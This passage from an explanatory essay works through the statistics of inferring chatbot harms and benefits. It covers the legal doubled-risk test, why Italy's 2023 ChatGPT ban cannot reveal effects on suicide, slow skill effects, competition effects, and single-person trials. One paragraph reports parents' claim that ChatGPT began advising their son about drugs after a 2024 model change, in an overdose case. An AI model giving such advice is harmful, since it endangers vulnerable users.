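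The formula can fail completely when an exposure makes harm happen sooner. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts also treat an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later. Suppose 100 people take a drug and all have a heart attack within ten years. Without the drug, they would all still have had one within ten years, but later. The ten-year relative risk is 1, so the formula gives a probability of zero, even though the drug hastened every heart attack. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* uses a similar example to show that comparing rates instead of risks does not generally solve the problem.

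A doubled risk can also mislead in the claimant's favour. The lower limit holds only if exposed and unexposed people were otherwise comparable. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that most research on suspected harms is observational because researchers can't deliberately expose people to something they think is dangerous. If lonely people are more likely both to use a companion chatbot and to become depressed, users could have twice the rate of depression even if the chatbot had no effect. The claimant may also differ from the people in the study.

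A doubled risk in a sound study of people like the claimant is enough to make causation more likely than not. A smaller increase leaves the question open, and a claimant with no other evidence then loses because she has the burden of proof. Chatbot cases usually have other evidence, since the company may have stored every message. The messages can show what the chatbot said and how the person replied, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot.

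### Why the Italian ban can't show an effect on suicide

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the relative risk of suicide among chatbot users, and a short ban could not provide one. Eurostat counted 3,746 suicides in Italy in 2023, as Magenta (2026) reports in *Deaths by suicide in the EU decline; 76.4 per cent are men*. That is about 312 a month. Istat, the Italian statistics office, gives a figure of 3,906 for 2022 in its yearbook chapter *Sanità e salute*, or about 325 a month.

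The number varies from month to month by chance. If the deaths are independent of each other, its standard deviation is the square root of the average, √312 ≈ 18. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a test at the 5% level. This requires an effect of about 2.8 standard deviations, because the result has to clear a threshold of 1.96 and needs a margin of 0.84 to do so four times out of five. For a one-month ban, that means

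2.8 × 18 ≈ 50 deaths, or 16% of 312.

Suppose 5% of Italians used ChatGPT and their risk of suicide was average. Users would then account for about 16 of the 312 deaths. For the ban to add 50 deaths, it would have to raise users' risk to about 4.2 times its usual level.

If ChatGPT was causing suicides, the ban would have been even less informative. A ban of this length could have prevented at most the 16 suicides among users, a fall of less than one standard deviation, so it could not have revealed the harm even if ChatGPT had caused all of them.

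Both assumptions about users are uncertain. In Poland, ChatGPT's website reached 9.6% of internet users in April 2023, according to Gemius' *ChatGPT on top* (2023). If 10% of Italians used it, the necessary increase would be about 160%. But users probably had a lower risk of suicide than average because they were young. Ipsos iris' *The rapid growth of ChatGPT's audience has subsided* (2023), which does not cover Italy, reports that 68% of ChatGPT's audience was aged 15 to 34. This age group makes up about a fifth of Italy's population but accounted for only 13.6% of its suicides in 2022, according to Istat's *Giornata mondiale della salute mentale* (2025).

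Restricting the analysis to people aged 15 to 34 helps less than one might expect. This group has about 42 suicides a month, so chance variation is larger relative to the total, and the smallest detectable change is 43%. If about a sixth of the group used ChatGPT, users' risk would still have to rise by about 260% to produce a change that large.

These calculations also assume that researchers know how many suicides to expect without the ban. If they estimated that number from a single earlier month, the smallest detectable change in the national total would rise from 16% to 22%. Using more months would help, but trends differ by age. Istat's *Cause di morte in Italia* (2026) reports that the suicide rate fell in 2023 among people aged 50 to 64 and over 80, and was stable among those under 50, after a sharp rise in 2021.

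Smaller effects would take decades to detect this way. If losing ChatGPT raised users' risk by 20%, the national total would rise by 1%. Detecting that rise would require records of about 78,000 deaths, or 21 years of Italian data with the ban in force throughout. Linking OpenAI's user records to the death register would be much more effective, because it would exclude people who never used the chatbot. Even then, one month of data on 5% of Italians could reveal only changes of about 70% or more.

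### Four weeks and forty years

Many of the effects people care about most build up slowly. Suppose relying on a chatbot lowers a programmer's skills by another 2% each year, compared with not relying on one. The difference would be about 0.15% after the four weeks of the Italian ban, which no study of GitHub could detect, and 18% after ten years. Health and friendships may change just as gradually. Even the longest studies are too short to show this, since the Danish earnings records cover only the two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the largest losses in the Chinese entrance exams were measured over the same period.

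A ban or an outage also leaves earlier changes in place. For example, a woman in Italy who learned to program with ChatGPT and found a job as a developer might produce less for a month when the country blocks it, but she would keep the job. Comparing her with French developers can reveal only the dip in output, because the French had ChatGPT during the same earlier months and some of them changed careers too. The estimated effect may therefore be small even if the chatbot changed her life a great deal.

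The effect on one person also depends on who else has the tool. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and applicants who use a chatbot are twice as likely to be hired as those who don't.

| Other applicants with a chatbot | Her chance with it | Her chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| Half | 13% | 7% |
| All | 10% | 5% |

A staggered launch that reaches half the applicants would show that access raises the chance of a job by about 7 percentage points, which is correct while only half have it. Once everyone has it, each applicant's chance is back at 10%, the same as if chatbots did not exist. If one applicant then gave hers up, her chance would fall to 5%. Whether the chatbot helped her depends on whether we compare her life with one in which nobody had a chatbot or one in which only she had none.

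This matters most where people compete for a fixed number of places. If AI lowered every Chinese student's entrance exam score by the same percentage, the same students would get into the best universities, even though every student would have learned less. It matters less for outcomes such as health, where one person's gain doesn't usually make another worse off.

Finally, the product keeps changing. In spring 2023, ChatGPT could not carry details from one conversation to the next, so the Italian ban is weak evidence about the effect of losing a chatbot that has stored details about someone for years. Changes can also affect safety. In the overdose case that CNA reports, the parents claim that ChatGPT first refused to advise their son about drugs, then began to do so after OpenAI launched a new model in 2024. OpenAI says the version he used is no longer available. Anyone who has used ChatGPT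 since 2022 has used several versions, and most natural experiments measure the effect of only one or two.

### Experiments on one person

For some outcomes, a person can find out how a chatbot affects her by running an experiment on herself, which medical researchers call an N-of-1 trial. A translator, for example, could toss a coin each morning to decide whether she may use a chatbot that day, and record how many pages she finishes. After 20 days with it and 20 without, she could compare the averages. Because the coin toss is random, her busy and tired days should be spread fairly evenly over both groups.

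A permutation test, which shuffles the labels "with" and "without" among her 40 days, shows how easily chance could have produced the difference.

An experiment with 20 days of chatbot use and 20 days without it can reliably detect only a large effect on one person's output. If that output normally varies by 20% from day to day, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 6.3%. An 80% chance of detecting a 10% effect requires about 63 days of each kind, or six months of work. Outages provide a natural version of this experiment, but they are too rare and too short to measure the effect on one person. The 21 ChatGPT outages in the study of American share trading were spread over two years.

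A trial that switches one person's chatbot access on and off suits outcomes that respond within hours and then return to normal, such as task time, errors or that evening's mood. It does not suit skills, because if the person learns a technique from the chatbot on Monday and uses it without the chatbot on Tuesday, Tuesday's output rises too and the measured difference shrinks. Longer periods, such as randomly assigned fortnights, reduce this problem but yield fewer comparisons a year. No such trial can measure the effect on a career or a marriage, because the person can't go back and start it again.

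She also knows which days she has a chatbot, so she may save certain jobs for them, as some of the South Koreans who gave up chatbots for four days did. If she saves the jobs that are quickest with a chatbot, the chatbot will seem more useful than it is. To prevent this, she could list the day's jobs before tossing the coin, or toss it separately for each job. Her expectations can still affect how hard she works or how she rates her mood, because she would notice a placebo chatbot.

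If many people run the same trial, researchers can estimate how much the effect varies between people, which they can't do with an ordinary experiment. Suppose a hundred translators each complete 40 days of the trial. The chatbot raises output by 5% on average, and the individual results have a standard deviation of 10%. Part of that spread is noise, since each result has a standard error of 6.3%. Subtracting the noise leaves a standard deviation of √(10² − 6.3²) ≈ 7.8% for the true effects. If those effects follow a bell curve, the chatbot slows down about a quarter of the translators.

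For the translator herself, the result is still an average over days. If she meets her target on 66% of days with the chatbot and 60% of days without it, the chatbot may have changed the outcome on anywhere from 6% to 74% of days, and she can't tell which days those were.
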